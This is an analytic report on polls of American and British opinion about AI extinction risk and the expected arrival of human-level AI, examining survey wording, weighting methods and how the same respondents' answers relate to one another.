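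The age groups also changed inconsistently. Among people aged 30–44, expectations fell by 14 points while concern hardly moved. Among adults under 30, expectations fell by nine points and concern rose by 16. Both figures rose among people aged 45–64. A common shift in expectations therefore doesn't explain the growth in concern. If it did, the groups whose expectations changed most should also have shown the largest changes in concern, in the same direction.

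Adults under 30 went from being the most concerned age group to the least. In the follow-up poll of April 2023, 60% of them were concerned about AI ending humanity. By March 2025 the figure was 27%, even though 60% of them expected smarter AI. The drop is far too large to be sampling error, though some of it may come from the different questions asked before the one on extinction. Over the same two years, concern among people aged 65 and over rose from 30% to 35%.

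Group tables can also narrow the range of possible overlaps. The toplines for the whole 2026 sample are consistent with nobody both expecting smarter AI and being concerned about extinction. Among Democrats, however, 59% expected it and 52% were concerned, which adds up to 111%, so at least 11% of Democrats must have held both views. Democrats made up about a third of the sample, so at least 4% of all respondents held both. If the two views were unrelated, about 24% of all respondents would have held both, so a minimum of 4% still allows a strong negative link.

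### The split between liberals and conservatives in 2026

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. A typical YouGov sample of 1,100 people might include 300 liberals, which would give that group a margin of error of roughly seven points, well below the 19-point rise among liberals.

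The timing of the wider gap in September is puzzling, because concern had risen by similar amounts in both parties in the year before April 2026. It rose 14 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans, leaving the parties only four points apart. Part of the September gap may exist because ideology divides people more sharply than party does, as many Democrats call themselves moderates. But the parties may also have moved apart over the summer. In a poll of 18–21 September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. That question isn't specifically about extinction, so its 24-point gap can't be compared directly with the four-point gap in April. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned that month about a potential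 threat to human survival, but this can't be compared directly with YouGov's results either, because the wording was different.

A growing expectation of smarter AI doesn't seem to explain why liberals became more afraid, because liberals and conservatives appear to differ little on the intelligence question. YouGov's tables for that question don't include ideology, but party and past vote are reasonable substitutes. In April 2026, 59% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans expected smarter AI, a difference within the margin of error. So did 54% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 55% of those who had voted for Donald Trump. A year earlier, 66% of Trump's voters and 60% of Harris's had expected it.

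The share of Democrats who expected AI to surpass people also fell slightly, from 62% to 59%, in the year when their concern about extinction rose most. So the divide over extinction is probably not mainly about whether AI will surpass people. Liberals may have become more convinced that such AI would be dangerous, or less confident that the people in charge would control it. Or their expectations may have risen between April and September, after YouGov's spring survey.

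Even a large ideological gap in concern is weak evidence about individuals. If liberals in September expected smarter AI as often as Democrats had in April, at least 20% of them must have both expected it and been concerned about extinction, because 59% and 61% add up to 120%. The overlap would have been about 36% if the two views were unrelated, and could have been as high as 59%. Liberals who doubted that AI would ever surpass people could therefore have been either more or less concerned about extinction than liberals who expected it to.

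## Rethink Priorities' polls of 2023

On 14 April 2023, eleven days after YouGov's first large poll on AI and extinction, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults to see whether YouGov's results would hold up under different wording. The poll asked separately how likely people thought extinction was and how much they worried about AI, which YouGov's word "concerned" can conflate. It also asked how likely extinction was by given deadlines. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the results and analyses how the same people's answers to different questions were related.

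### From a Prolific sample to a national estimate

The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Each earned £0.75 for about five minutes. The listing said only that the survey was about current attitudes, so it shouldn't have attracted people with a special interest in AI. Of the 2,523 people recruited, 2,444 consented, answered the questions and passed two attention checks. Elsey and Moss set no quotas, so the sample could easily have contained too many young people or Democrats.

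They corrected for this with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). They first fitted a statistical model of how each answer varied with a person's age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. "Multilevel" means the model estimates a small group's answer partly from its own members and partly from comparable people elsewhere. If only three respondents live in Wyoming, for instance, the model relies mostly on the answers of similar people in other states.

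Elsey and Moss then listed every combination of these traits, such as Democratic women over 65 who live in Ohio and have a degree, and used the model to predict how people in each group would answer. They averaged the predictions to get the national figure, weighting each one by the number of American adults in the group. They took the group sizes from Census Bureau data, except for party, which they estimated from a large election study.

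To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 75% of people under 45 and 55% of older people expect AI to surpass humans, and 80% of the sample is under 45. The raw result is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 55 = 71%. If only 45% of the country's adults are under 45, the national estimate is 0.45 × 75 + 0.55 × 55 = 64%.

MRP assumes that Prolific users answer like other people with the same traits. Someone who earns money on survey websites may well know more about technology than a neighbour of the same age, education and party, and MRP can't correct for that. Elsey and Moss partly tested this assumption by reweighting the sample by how often people used the internet. The estimates hardly changed, and infrequent users tended to be more concerned about AI than frequent ones. No online poll can reach the roughly 7% of adults who never use the internet.

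### Smarter AI eventually, extinction within 50 years

The arrival question was almost the same as YouGov's. AI Impacts lists the full answers.

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| It already is | 10% |
| Extremely likely | 15% |
| Highly likely | 19% |
| Moderately likely | 22% |
| Only slightly likely | 15% |
| Not at all likely | 15% |

The headline figure of 67% for "moderately likely or more" is the sum of the top four rows, with a small difference from rounding, so it includes people who thought AI was already smarter. Like YouGov, Rethink Priorities left "more intelligent" undefined and gave no date.

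The extinction questions did set deadlines, of 10 and 50 years. An estimated 9% of adults thought human extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought it was within 50 years. "Not at all likely" was the most common answer to both questions. YouGov asked about extinction from AI the same month without a deadline, and 44% called it likely (17% very likely and 27% somewhat likely). Some of that gap probably comes from the answer options, since "somewhat likely" is a weaker claim than "moderately likely". People answering without a deadline may also have been thinking of the distant future.

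If everyone answered consistently, the 22% of adults who thought extinction at least moderately likely by 2073 include the 9% who thought it at least moderately likely by 2033. The other 13%, more than half of the 22%, thought it at least moderately likely by 2073 but not by 2033.

Some of these people probably expected dangerous AI to arrive after 2033, but a longer deadline raises the probability even for someone with no opinion about when it will arrive. A person who thinks that every decade carries a 5% risk should answer 5% for 10 years and 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, for 50 years. They might reasonably call the first "only slightly likely" and the second "moderately likely".

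GovAI's 2018 survey gives another reason for doubt. Its median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving within ten years. If opinion was similar in 2023, many people expected very capable AI within a decade but didn't think extinction was likely by then. Rethink Priorities also asked each respondent about both the 10-year and 50-year deadlines, and someone who has just answered for 10 years may feel that their answer for 50 should be higher. Showing each deadline to a different random half of the sample would have avoided this.

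The overall results rule out a strong positive link between expecting superhuman AI and expecting extinction. 67% of adults thought superhuman AI at least moderately likely and 22% thought the same of extinction within 50 years, so at least 45% thought this of superhuman AI but not of extinction. If everyone in the 22% expected superhuman AI, two-thirds of the people who expected it would not have thought extinction at least moderately likely, and the correlation between the two yes/no answers would be only +0.37. If nobody in the 22% expected superhuman AI, the correlation would be −0.76.

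Respondents may also have understated their fears to avoid looking foolish. Elsey and Moss checked for this by asking what share of Americans would call extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely, reasoning that people are more candid about others than about themselves. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who gave that answer themselves. Some people may have hidden their own views, or people may overestimate how frightened others are. The data can't separate the two explanations.

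### What predicted daily worry

Elsey and Moss also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about negative effects AI could have on them or society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all. To find out who worried more, Elsey and Moss used multiple regression, which compares people who differ on one question but gave the same answers to the others.

Rethink Priorities compared three predictors of worry: whether people expected AI to do more good or more harm, how likely they thought extinction was within 50 years, and how likely they thought AI was to become more intelligent than people. The researchers also controlled for age, race, sex, region, education, income and party. They treated each set of answers as an ordered scale without assuming equal steps, so moving from "not at all likely" to "only slightly likely" could go with a bigger change in worry than moving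 from "highly" to "extremely", as long as worry changed in the same direction at every step. They then predicted how much people would worry at each point on one scale, holding the other AI answers at the sample's median.

Expecting AI to do more harm than good was the strongest predictor of worry. Believing that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years came next, and believing that it would surpass people came last. Elsey and Moss rank these associations in the text but show their sizes only in charts.

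The regression ranked predictors of worry about AI in general, and the worry question covered everything from lost jobs to the end of humanity. Expecting superhuman AI and the estimated likelihood of extinction were both predictors, so the regression does not show whether people who expected superhuman AI also thought extinction more likely.

Superhuman AI's last place in the ranking isn't evidence against bundling either. If expecting superhuman AI makes people think extinction more likely, and thinking extinction likely makes them worry, a regression that holds the extinction answer constant will hide the effect. Suppose 40 of 100 people who expect superhuman AI think extinction likely, compared with 10 of 100 who doubt it will come. Suppose also that, in both groups, half of those who think extinction likely worry a lot, as do a tenth of the rest. Then 26 of the 100 who expect superhuman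 AI worry a lot (20 + 6), compared with 14 of the 100 who doubt it will come (5 + 9). Yet a comparison of people with the same view of extinction would find no difference in worry between the two groups.

The most relevant result is in the appendix, where Elsey and Moss chart the Spearman correlation between every pair of AI questions, including the arrival question with each of the extinction questions. A Spearman correlation measures whether people who rank higher on one scale also tend to rank higher on the other, without controlling for anything else. Neither Zhang and Dafoe nor YouGov published this kind of link between the same person's answers. Elsey and Moss don't discuss these pairs in their text, and their analysis concentrates on worry and policy. Because the arrival question had no date, the correlation concerns whether superhuman AI will exist, not how soon.

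Elsey and Moss offer two explanations for why general harm ranked first. Losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction, so it may cause more everyday worry. Alternatively, the good-or-harm question may be a catch-all that covers every kind of fear about AI. The second explanation seems more likely, because asking whether AI will do harm is nearly the same as asking whether people worry about its negative effects.

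Other surveys also suggest that people have a general level of concern about AI. When Clearer Thinking, a website that runs psychological studies, asked about 16 possible worries, a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers, and the average correlation between two worries was 0.48. Rethink Priorities found something similar in early 2025 in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, a survey of about 5,600 adults. People who agreed that AI poses significant danger also tended to agree with a statement that put bias and privacy ahead of more speculative harms, although campaigners often treat the two as rival positions.

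A general attitude of this kind could easily link extinction estimates to worry. It is less likely to link them to the expectation that AI will surpass people, because that expectation isn't in itself a complaint about AI. Enthusiasts may be more likely than critics to hold it, which would weaken or even reverse this effect.

The policy regressions provide little evidence about when people expect human-level AI to arrive. People were more likely to support a pause on some AI research if they expected more harm from AI, worried more about it, or thought extinction within 50 years was more likely. Worry and the perceived likelihood of extinction were also associated with more support for a federal regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, but these associations were not robust. Rethink Priorities does not mention the belief that AI would surpass people when discussing either policy.

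### Older people and women

Views on when human-level AI would arrive and whether it could cause extinction varied together most clearly by age. Older respondents were considerably more sceptical that AI would ever surpass people, and they were also less likely to see any chance that it would cause extinction. This pattern across age groups would be expected if people who hold one of these views tend to hold the other.

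Age could also produce a positive correlation between expecting superhuman AI and expecting extinction across the whole sample, even if the two beliefs were unrelated among people of the same age. The effect would probably be small. Suppose that 80% of younger people expect superhuman AI and 30% expect extinction, that the figures for older people are 50% and 15%, and that the two beliefs are unrelated within each group. If the groups are the same size, the correlation across everyone is only about +0.06. A much larger correlation would need an explanation other than age.

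Older people doubted both superhuman AI and extinction, but respondents in the oldest bracket appeared to be the most supportive of an AI pause. Perhaps they were thinking of fraud, lost jobs or the pace of change, none of which requires superhuman AI.

Women were also more sceptical than men that AI would surpass people, yet they expected more harm from it and were more likely to support a pause and a regulator. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause. If fear of AI depended mainly on expecting it to become superhuman, women would be less worried than men. YouGov also found a similar pattern of differences between men and women in 2025.

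The women's answers concern harm and policy, however, and Elsey and Moss report no difference between the sexes in how likely they thought extinction was. The closest evidence is a question about which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction. Only 4% of adults chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. Republicans chose AI more often than Democrats (6% against 3%), and Elsey and Moss write that men differed from women in much the same way. Men may therefore have been slightly more likely than women both to expect superhuman AI and to name AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

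But Republicans and men were also less likely to choose climate change, which left more of them to pick another threat. Respondents could name only one threat, and one author pointed out in a discussion of the Rethink Priorities results that AI could have been many people's second choice without showing up.

### Extinction by 2100

In late spring 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by prominent AI researchers and executives. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 2–3 June Rethink Priorities asked new respondents from Prolific about the statement, again using MRP to estimate national opinion. An estimated 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. On a separate question, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it.

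This time respondents gave the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage. The mean was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was around 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean, so medians or ranks would be safer than means for comparing people who expect AI with people who doubt it. A difference in means would depend heavily on which group contained more of that minority.

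In June, half of adults put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 15% or more, while in April only 22% had called extinction within 50 years at least moderately likely. The June question covered 27 more years, which can explain some of the apparent increase. Many people probably also wouldn't describe a 15% chance as "moderately likely", and asking for a percentage may itself have raised the answers. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who give a probability don't necessarily understand what it implies.

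The published results from June don't include a question about when human-level AI will arrive, so they can't show whether people who expected it gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Someone who answered zero may have thought that such AI would never exist, or that it would come and be harmless. The survey included three further questions about AI, but Rethink Priorities withheld the answers for private analysis.

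Daily worry hardly changed between April and June 2023, despite the publicity for the statement. A randomly chosen American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one chosen in April, where 50% would mean no change. By early 2025, the chance compared with April 2023 was 59%, according to Rethink Priorities. The share worrying at least "a fair amount" had therefore grown, but nobody had asked those respondents comparable questions about the arrival of superhuman AI, so the trend can't be traced to a change in when or whether they expected it.

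### People who said "not yet"

Later that summer, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans, also from Prolific, to explain their views of the statement in their own words. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, one researcher sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a second reviewed the sorting. A comment could fall under more than one theme.

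| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The "not yet" comments are the best evidence from the 2023 studies that some people connect timing with risk. About 74 people, nearly 7% of the whole sample, made such a comment without being prompted to mention timing. They outnumbered the people who argued that AI would stay under control or would never be capable of such harm. Rethink Priorities' press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), gives a figure of 7.9% for these comments, but in the study that is the share who mentioned both "not yet" and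 "other priorities".

Some of these respondents were clearly forecasting. One wrote that any such risk was "years, decades, if not a century off", and another did not expect AI to threaten extinction within the next hundred years. A third had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and said that it still had not happened 39 years later.

Roughly half of the comments quoted in the study, though, are mainly about the AI of 2023. One person couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to transcribe text messages reliably and concluded that dangerous AI couldn't be close. Another thought that AI might reach a worrying level "in a few years" but still disagreed with the statement. Rethink Priorities found it striking that so many people treated AI's present harmlessness as reason enough not to worry now. These people may also have been making assumptions about timing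 that they didn't state, such as that progress would be slow or that governments would have time to react once the danger became obvious.

The comments are also more about priorities than probabilities, since someone who thinks AI is fairly likely to cause extinction may still want governments to deal with climate change first. The statement encouraged such answers by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than a third of the people who said "not yet" also said that other problems mattered more. They saw AI's distant arrival as a reason to postpone action, but it may not have affected how likely they thought extinction was.

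In April, younger people were more likely than older people to see some chance of extinction, but in June, people aged 18 to 24 disagreed with the statement more than any other age group. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of the younger half cited other priorities in their comments, compared with 27.8% of the older half, and many of these comments mentioned climate change. Young people may have thought extinction from AI more likely than older people did but still given it lower priority.

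Rethink Priorities acknowledged that people's explanations of their own opinions are often rationalisations. Someone who dislikes alarming talk about AI may say "not yet" because it sounds reasonable. The sample was also unweighted, and the researchers coded only the comments of people who disagreed with the statement. To show that timing separates the two sides, they would need to know how many of the people who agreed thought AI was a distant threat. If that share was also about a fifth, timing would be unrelated to which side people took. Most of those who agreed just repeated that AI was risky, without saying when they expected the danger.

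## Polls that ask for a date: AIMS, the AI Policy Institute and Public First

Rethink Priorities and YouGov asked Americans whether AI would surpass people, but not when. The Sentience Institute, the AI Policy Institute and Public First have all asked when AI will reach the human level, and also about its dangers. Roughly half of Americans expected human-level AI by about 2028 in two of these polls and by the end of the 2030s in the third.

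### How AIMS asked for dates

The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to machines that might have feelings, began its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) in 2021. It collected one sample that year and two in 2023, with 3,500 respondents in total. The dates for human-level AI come from a supplement that ran from May to July 2023, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023). The supplement surveyed 1,099 US adults, recruited from commercial online panels and matched to the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The match was close enough that weighting barely reduced precision.

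Respondents guessed how many years it would take to create the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), the first human-level AI and the first artificial superintelligence. They could also answer that each already existed or never would. Humanist Perspectives' *AI’s Moment is Here. Let’s Get it Right* (2023) gives the shares who chose those two answers. The medians, from *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), leave out people who answered "never". The last row comes from the main 2023 survey.

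| | Already exists | Will never exist | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 34% | 2% | 2 years |
| Human-level AI | 23% | 4% | 5 years |
| Superintelligence | 24% | 3% | 5 years |
| Sentient AI | 20% | 10% | 5 years |

Pauketat and colleagues defined "sentience" for respondents but not the other three terms. The Sentience Institute explains that experts disagree on the definitions and that it wanted a baseline of what the public understands by the words. The answers suggest that many people had little idea what the words meant. Researchers use "superintelligence" for something far beyond human-level AI, yet the median date was the same for both, and respondents were equally likely to think that each already existed.

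The Sentience Institute interprets the earlier date for AGI as showing that people expect AI to become general first and reach human level soon afterwards. But that reading assumes respondents had a view on a technical distinction that nobody had explained to them. It seems more likely that many took "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI in general, and were thinking of ChatGPT when they said it existed.

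Rethink Priorities' poll of April 2023 supports this suspicion. Only 10% of adults in that poll said AI was already more intelligent than people, but within three months 24% of the AIMS sample said superintelligence existed. Anyone who believes superintelligence exists ought to say that AI is already more intelligent than people. The AIMS supplement also included YouGov's question about AI becoming more intelligent than people, so anyone with the data could check how many respondents contradicted themselves.

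Defining the terms doesn't guarantee sensible answers, though. In December 2023, users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected AGI in 2032 by one definition and a weaker version in 2026. According to the Sentience Institute, the Metaculus forecasts implied that superintelligence would arrive about four years before AGI.

### What "already" and "never" do to the median

The medians count "already exists" as a wait of zero years, which makes the public seem more certain of imminent change than it was. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports a median of ten years among people who expected sentient AI in the future, but five years when people who thought it already existed are included.

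The other three medians also appear to count "already" as zero years. Of every 100 respondents, 34 said AGI already existed and 2 said it never would. The median of the remaining 98 answers falls at about the 49th, and the first 34 are zeros. So the median can be two years even if only 15 of the 64 people who gave a future date said two years or less. For human-level AI, a median of five years requires only 25 of the 73 people who gave a future date to have said five years or less, so most of them could have chosen a date well after 2028.

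Counting "already" as zero could also hide a link between dates and fear. Imagine 100 people whose answers about superintelligence divide roughly as they did in AIMS:

| Superintelligence | People | Of these, think extinction likely |
|---|---|---|
| Already exists | 25 | 10 |
| Within five years | 25 | 15 |
| Later | 50 | 25 |

Among people who think superintelligence doesn't exist yet, 60% of those who expect it within five years think extinction is likely, compared with 50% of those who expect it later. But if "already" counts as zero years, the 50 people with the earliest answers include 25 who think extinction is likely, the same number as among the 50 with later answers, so the link between earlier dates and fear disappears. This could easily happen in a real poll, because people who think ChatGPT is a superintelligence have seen that it hasn't caused extinction.

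The medians leave out the 3% of the sample who answered "never". This hardly changes the medians, but the people left out have the least reason to fear extinction from superintelligence. Humanist Perspectives reports that 44% of all respondents agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. If nobody who answered "never" had agreed, the correlation between expecting superintelligence at all and thinking extinction likely would be about 0.16. Pauketat and colleagues cite research in which an effect of that size is typical for psychology. An analyst who also dropped the "never" answers would miss this correlation entirely.

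The date questions also had no "not sure" option. AIMS did offer one in 2023 when it asked whether AI could ever be sentient, and 38% chose it, while 24% said AI could never be sentient. But when the question was how many years sentient AI would take, only 10% said it would never happen. Anyone who thinks sentient AI is impossible should also have answered "never", so the format seems to have led some sceptics and many undecided people to name a year. If a large share of the dates are guesses made to get past the question, they will be only weakly related to respondents' other beliefs.

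### Extinction in the AIMS supplement

In the supplement, respondents rated their agreement with the statement "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and answered YouGov's question about how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. On the YouGov question, 52% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with the 46% YouGov had found in April.

The Sentience Institute usually reports that 48% of people with an opinion agreed with the statement about extinction. Among all respondents, 44% agreed. The average answer was 3.86 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly toward disagreement. The statement gave no timeframe.

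Some respondents to the same survey probably tended to agree with whatever they read. Among people with an opinion, 71% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow AI down, and 29% disagreed. But when the statement was reversed, 37% agreed that they *opposed* such regulation, eight points more than the 29%. Asking for a date in years has an advantage, because people who agree with every statement won't automatically appear to expect AI sooner.

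Everyone rated the statement about extinction before guessing any dates, so naming a year couldn't have made extinction seem more or less likely. But thinking about extinction first could have led people to guess earlier dates for powerful AI.

AIMS asked the same people how many years away they thought human-level AI was and asked them two questions about extinction, so its data could be used to test whether the answers are related. The published analyses don't report a correlation between them. Pauketat and colleagues describe how their measures of risk, trust and moral concern for AI were related, and they used regressions to see which demographic groups scored higher on each measure, but they didn't include the predicted dates in either analysis.

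*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the supplement, tested whether perceived risk from AI predicted support for policies. It measured perceived risk by averaging agreement with the extinction statement and three others, about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations. After controlling for trust, demographics and exposure to AI, people one standard deviation higher on perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for slowing AI development and 0.59 higher in support for banning some advanced AI. These effects are strong, but this analysis also left out the answers about arrival dates, so it doesn't show how those answers relate to perceived risk or policy support.

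Answers to the four risk questions were also highly consistent. Bullock and colleagues report a reliability score (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.88, which for four questions implies an average correlation of about 0.65 between any two. People who thought extinction likely therefore also tended to expect AI to harm them personally. As in Rethink Priorities' and Clearer Thinking's data, a general attitude to AI seems to shape answers about different dangers. If people who expected superintelligence soon turned out to fear both extinction and the lesser harms more, that would suggest they were simply more negative about AI.

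One finding in the supplement hints at a link in the opposite direction. Pauketat and colleagues asked how far current language models could reason, feel, seek power and so on. People who rated the models higher on these capacities tended to see less existential risk from AI and to trust it more. Those who said superintelligence already existed may well have been among them. This evidence is indirect, because the capacity score included friendliness and understanding of human values, which would be reassuring in any machine.

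Bullock and colleagues also found that people who encountered AI or read about it more often perceived slightly less risk from it (a correlation of −0.11). This seems to conflict with YouGov's finding, a few months earlier, that frequent users of AI tools were much more likely to be concerned about extinction than people who never used them. The measures differ, since the AIMS exposure score includes films and news stories, and only a quarter of its risk score concerns extinction.

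Between the main surveys of 2021 and 2023, respondents' expected dates for sentient AI became earlier, and the share who thought that AI may harm future generations rose from 69% to 75%. But ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have affected both answers separately. Neither question was about human-level AI or extinction.

The data from the supplement are public, so an analyst could calculate the missing correlation in an afternoon. With almost 1,100 respondents, even a correlation of 0.06 would be distinguishable from zero. The analyst would need to keep "already" and "never" as separate answers and compare people by the order of their dates, since one guess of 10,000 years would distort an average. Superintelligence is probably the best of the three milestones to use, because so many people seem to have misread "AGI".

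### The AI Policy Institute's polls

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI regulation and also polls on it. Its *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes* (2023) commits the institute to "advocate for a broad range of responsible policies" and refers to an urgent need to control AI development. YouGov carried out the institute's first poll on 18–21 July 2023, interviewing 1,001 voters online, with a margin of error of 3.3 points.

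According to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023), 76% of those voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Republicans (78%) and Democrats (75%) barely differed.

This figure is much higher than YouGov or AIMS found for concern about extinction because of the question's wording. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can agree that AI *could* *eventually* pose a threat, and a threat to humanity's existence needn't end in extinction. The question doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is or how worried they are. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* nevertheless reported that 76% expressed worry that machines "will pose a threat to humanity in the future".

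The AI Policy Institute states on its home page that 54% believe human-level AI (AGI) will be developed within five years, but gives no date or sample. The figure almost certainly comes from the July 2023 poll, which asked voters whether AGI was more or less than five years away. Another figure on the page, 62% concerned about AI against 21% excited, matches that poll exactly. If so, the 54% expected AGI by July 2028, and readers who take the page as current would wrongly think they expected it by 2031. The home page also needs checking against the original results, because it lists 82% as wanting to slow AI development, while the Benton Institute's summary gives 72%. Both give 8% for speeding it up.

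If both answers came from the same voters, at least 30% must have both expected AGI within five years and thought AI could threaten humanity. That minimum doesn't show that the two beliefs are linked, because unrelated answers would produce an overlap of 41%. The correlation could be anywhere from −0.52 to +0.61. When three-quarters of voters agree with a statement about danger, most people will agree with it whatever their view on timing, so a stronger claim would be needed to separate these groups.

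In its newer polling, the AI Policy Institute asked mostly about regulation, and not about when human-level AI would arrive or whether AI could cause extinction. For *AI Toplines*, published with the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10–11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points.

The nearest question about danger asked voters whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 84% agreed and 7% disagreed. Voters who doubted the risk but saw no harm in Congress looking into it could have answered either way, so the 84% doesn't measure how many thought the risk was serious. Two earlier questions had also mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

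Eighty-two percent agreed with another statement, that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Voters could agree with this regardless of when they expect such AI to arrive.

Eight of the policy questions gave arguments from both supporters and critics, and support ranged from 55% to 71%. The three statements about controlling AI came with no counterarguments, and agreement ranged from 82% to 86%. The subjects also differ, so the gap may not be due entirely to one-sided wording, but the higher numbers deserve more caution.

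The institute writes that most of its policy questions set each option against "its strongest objection", but the question behind its largest majority for regulation, 78% to 8%, did not. Voters read that safety rules would prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons or escaping human control. The question didn't mention the rules' possible drawbacks, or faster innovation as a benefit of having no regulation.

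Older people are now the most concerned about AI's risks, although they were the most sceptical of its abilities in 2023. In the June poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In Rethink Priorities' poll of April 2023, older people were the most doubtful that AI would ever surpass humans. In the main AIMS survey of 2023, 11% of people aged 55 and over thought that some AI was already sentient, compared with 26% of those aged 18 to 35. Most of older people's concern, like their support for a pause in 2023, is presumably about something other than extinction.

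### Public First's polls in America and Britain

Public First, a policy research firm, has asked similar questions in the United States and Britain. In its American poll, 55% believed AI would reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost unchanged from 56% a year earlier. The figure in its British poll was 47%, apparently for the same deadline. Sampling error would not explain an eight-point gap, even if each poll had surveyed only 1,000 people.

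Public First's American figure is surprisingly low compared with the other polls. The AI Policy Institute found that 54% expected human-level AI within five years of July 2023, and about half did in AIMS. If all three polls measured the same belief, almost nobody expected human-level AI to arrive between 2028 and 2039, which seems unlikely. Public First's poll may have had many more people who said they didn't know. The AI Policy Institute's question also offered a simple choice between more and less than five years, and people with no firm view may have picked the nearer date because AI was in the news.

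Public First's averages suggest that undecided respondents affected the results. In an earlier American poll, apparently from 2023, Public First reported that respondents on average expected human-level AGI between 2023 and 2029. If that average is the median of all respondents, and 56% of them expected human-level AI by the end of 2039, at most 6% can have chosen the 2030s. More likely, the average leaves out people who gave no date, or is the most common answer.

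In the British poll from the same period, Public First put the average between 2030 and 2039. Because answers were grouped into such wide periods, the British average could be as little as a year later than the American one, although it looks about a decade later.

Americans seem to expect human-level AI somewhat sooner than the British do, but they weren't more fearful about the two dangers that can be compared. In America, 59% thought AI was likely to increase unemployment, compared with 66% in Britain. Almost equal shares, 71% in America and 72% in Britain, were worried that AI-generated content could manipulate an election.

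Neither of these dangers is extinction, and AI could cause both without reaching human level, so expecting human-level AI later is no reason to worry less about them. The American poll included a question about superintelligence, which is a little closer to the subject of this report. Only 23% of respondents thought trying to create one was a good idea, and 44% hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to. People who don't know that anyone is building a superintelligence have probably given little thought to when it will arrive or what it might do.

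Figures on extinction from both countries would still make a very weak test. With only two countries to compare, the result would match the prediction half the time by chance, unless they tied. Britain and America also differ in their newspapers, job markets and trust in government to regulate companies, and any of these could affect how afraid people are of AI without changing when they expect it.

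## How wording changes the share of people who fear extinction

In US polls that asked about human extinction between August 2025 and September 2026, the share of people who feared or expected it from AI ranged from 16% to 73%. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for the political magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Less than four months later, Quinnipiac University found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a poll by the news site Politico that same month, 63% saw a risk that AI could end humanity, according to *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026).

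CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, a worry that covers far more than extinction. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), 9% of respondents in Britain named AI when asked, without any suggested answers, what might cause extinction.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
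|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
| Politico | September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Risk that AI could one day destroy humanity | 63% saw a risk |
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | US adults | Likelihood that AI will "destroy humanity" | 53% likely |
| YouGov | March–April 2026 | 1,099 US citizens | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% concerned |
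| YouGov | February–March 2026 | 2,177 US citizens | Concern that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race | 41% concerned |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| YouGov | August 2025 | 1,128 US citizens | Up to three likeliest causes of extinction, from a list | 16% chose AI |
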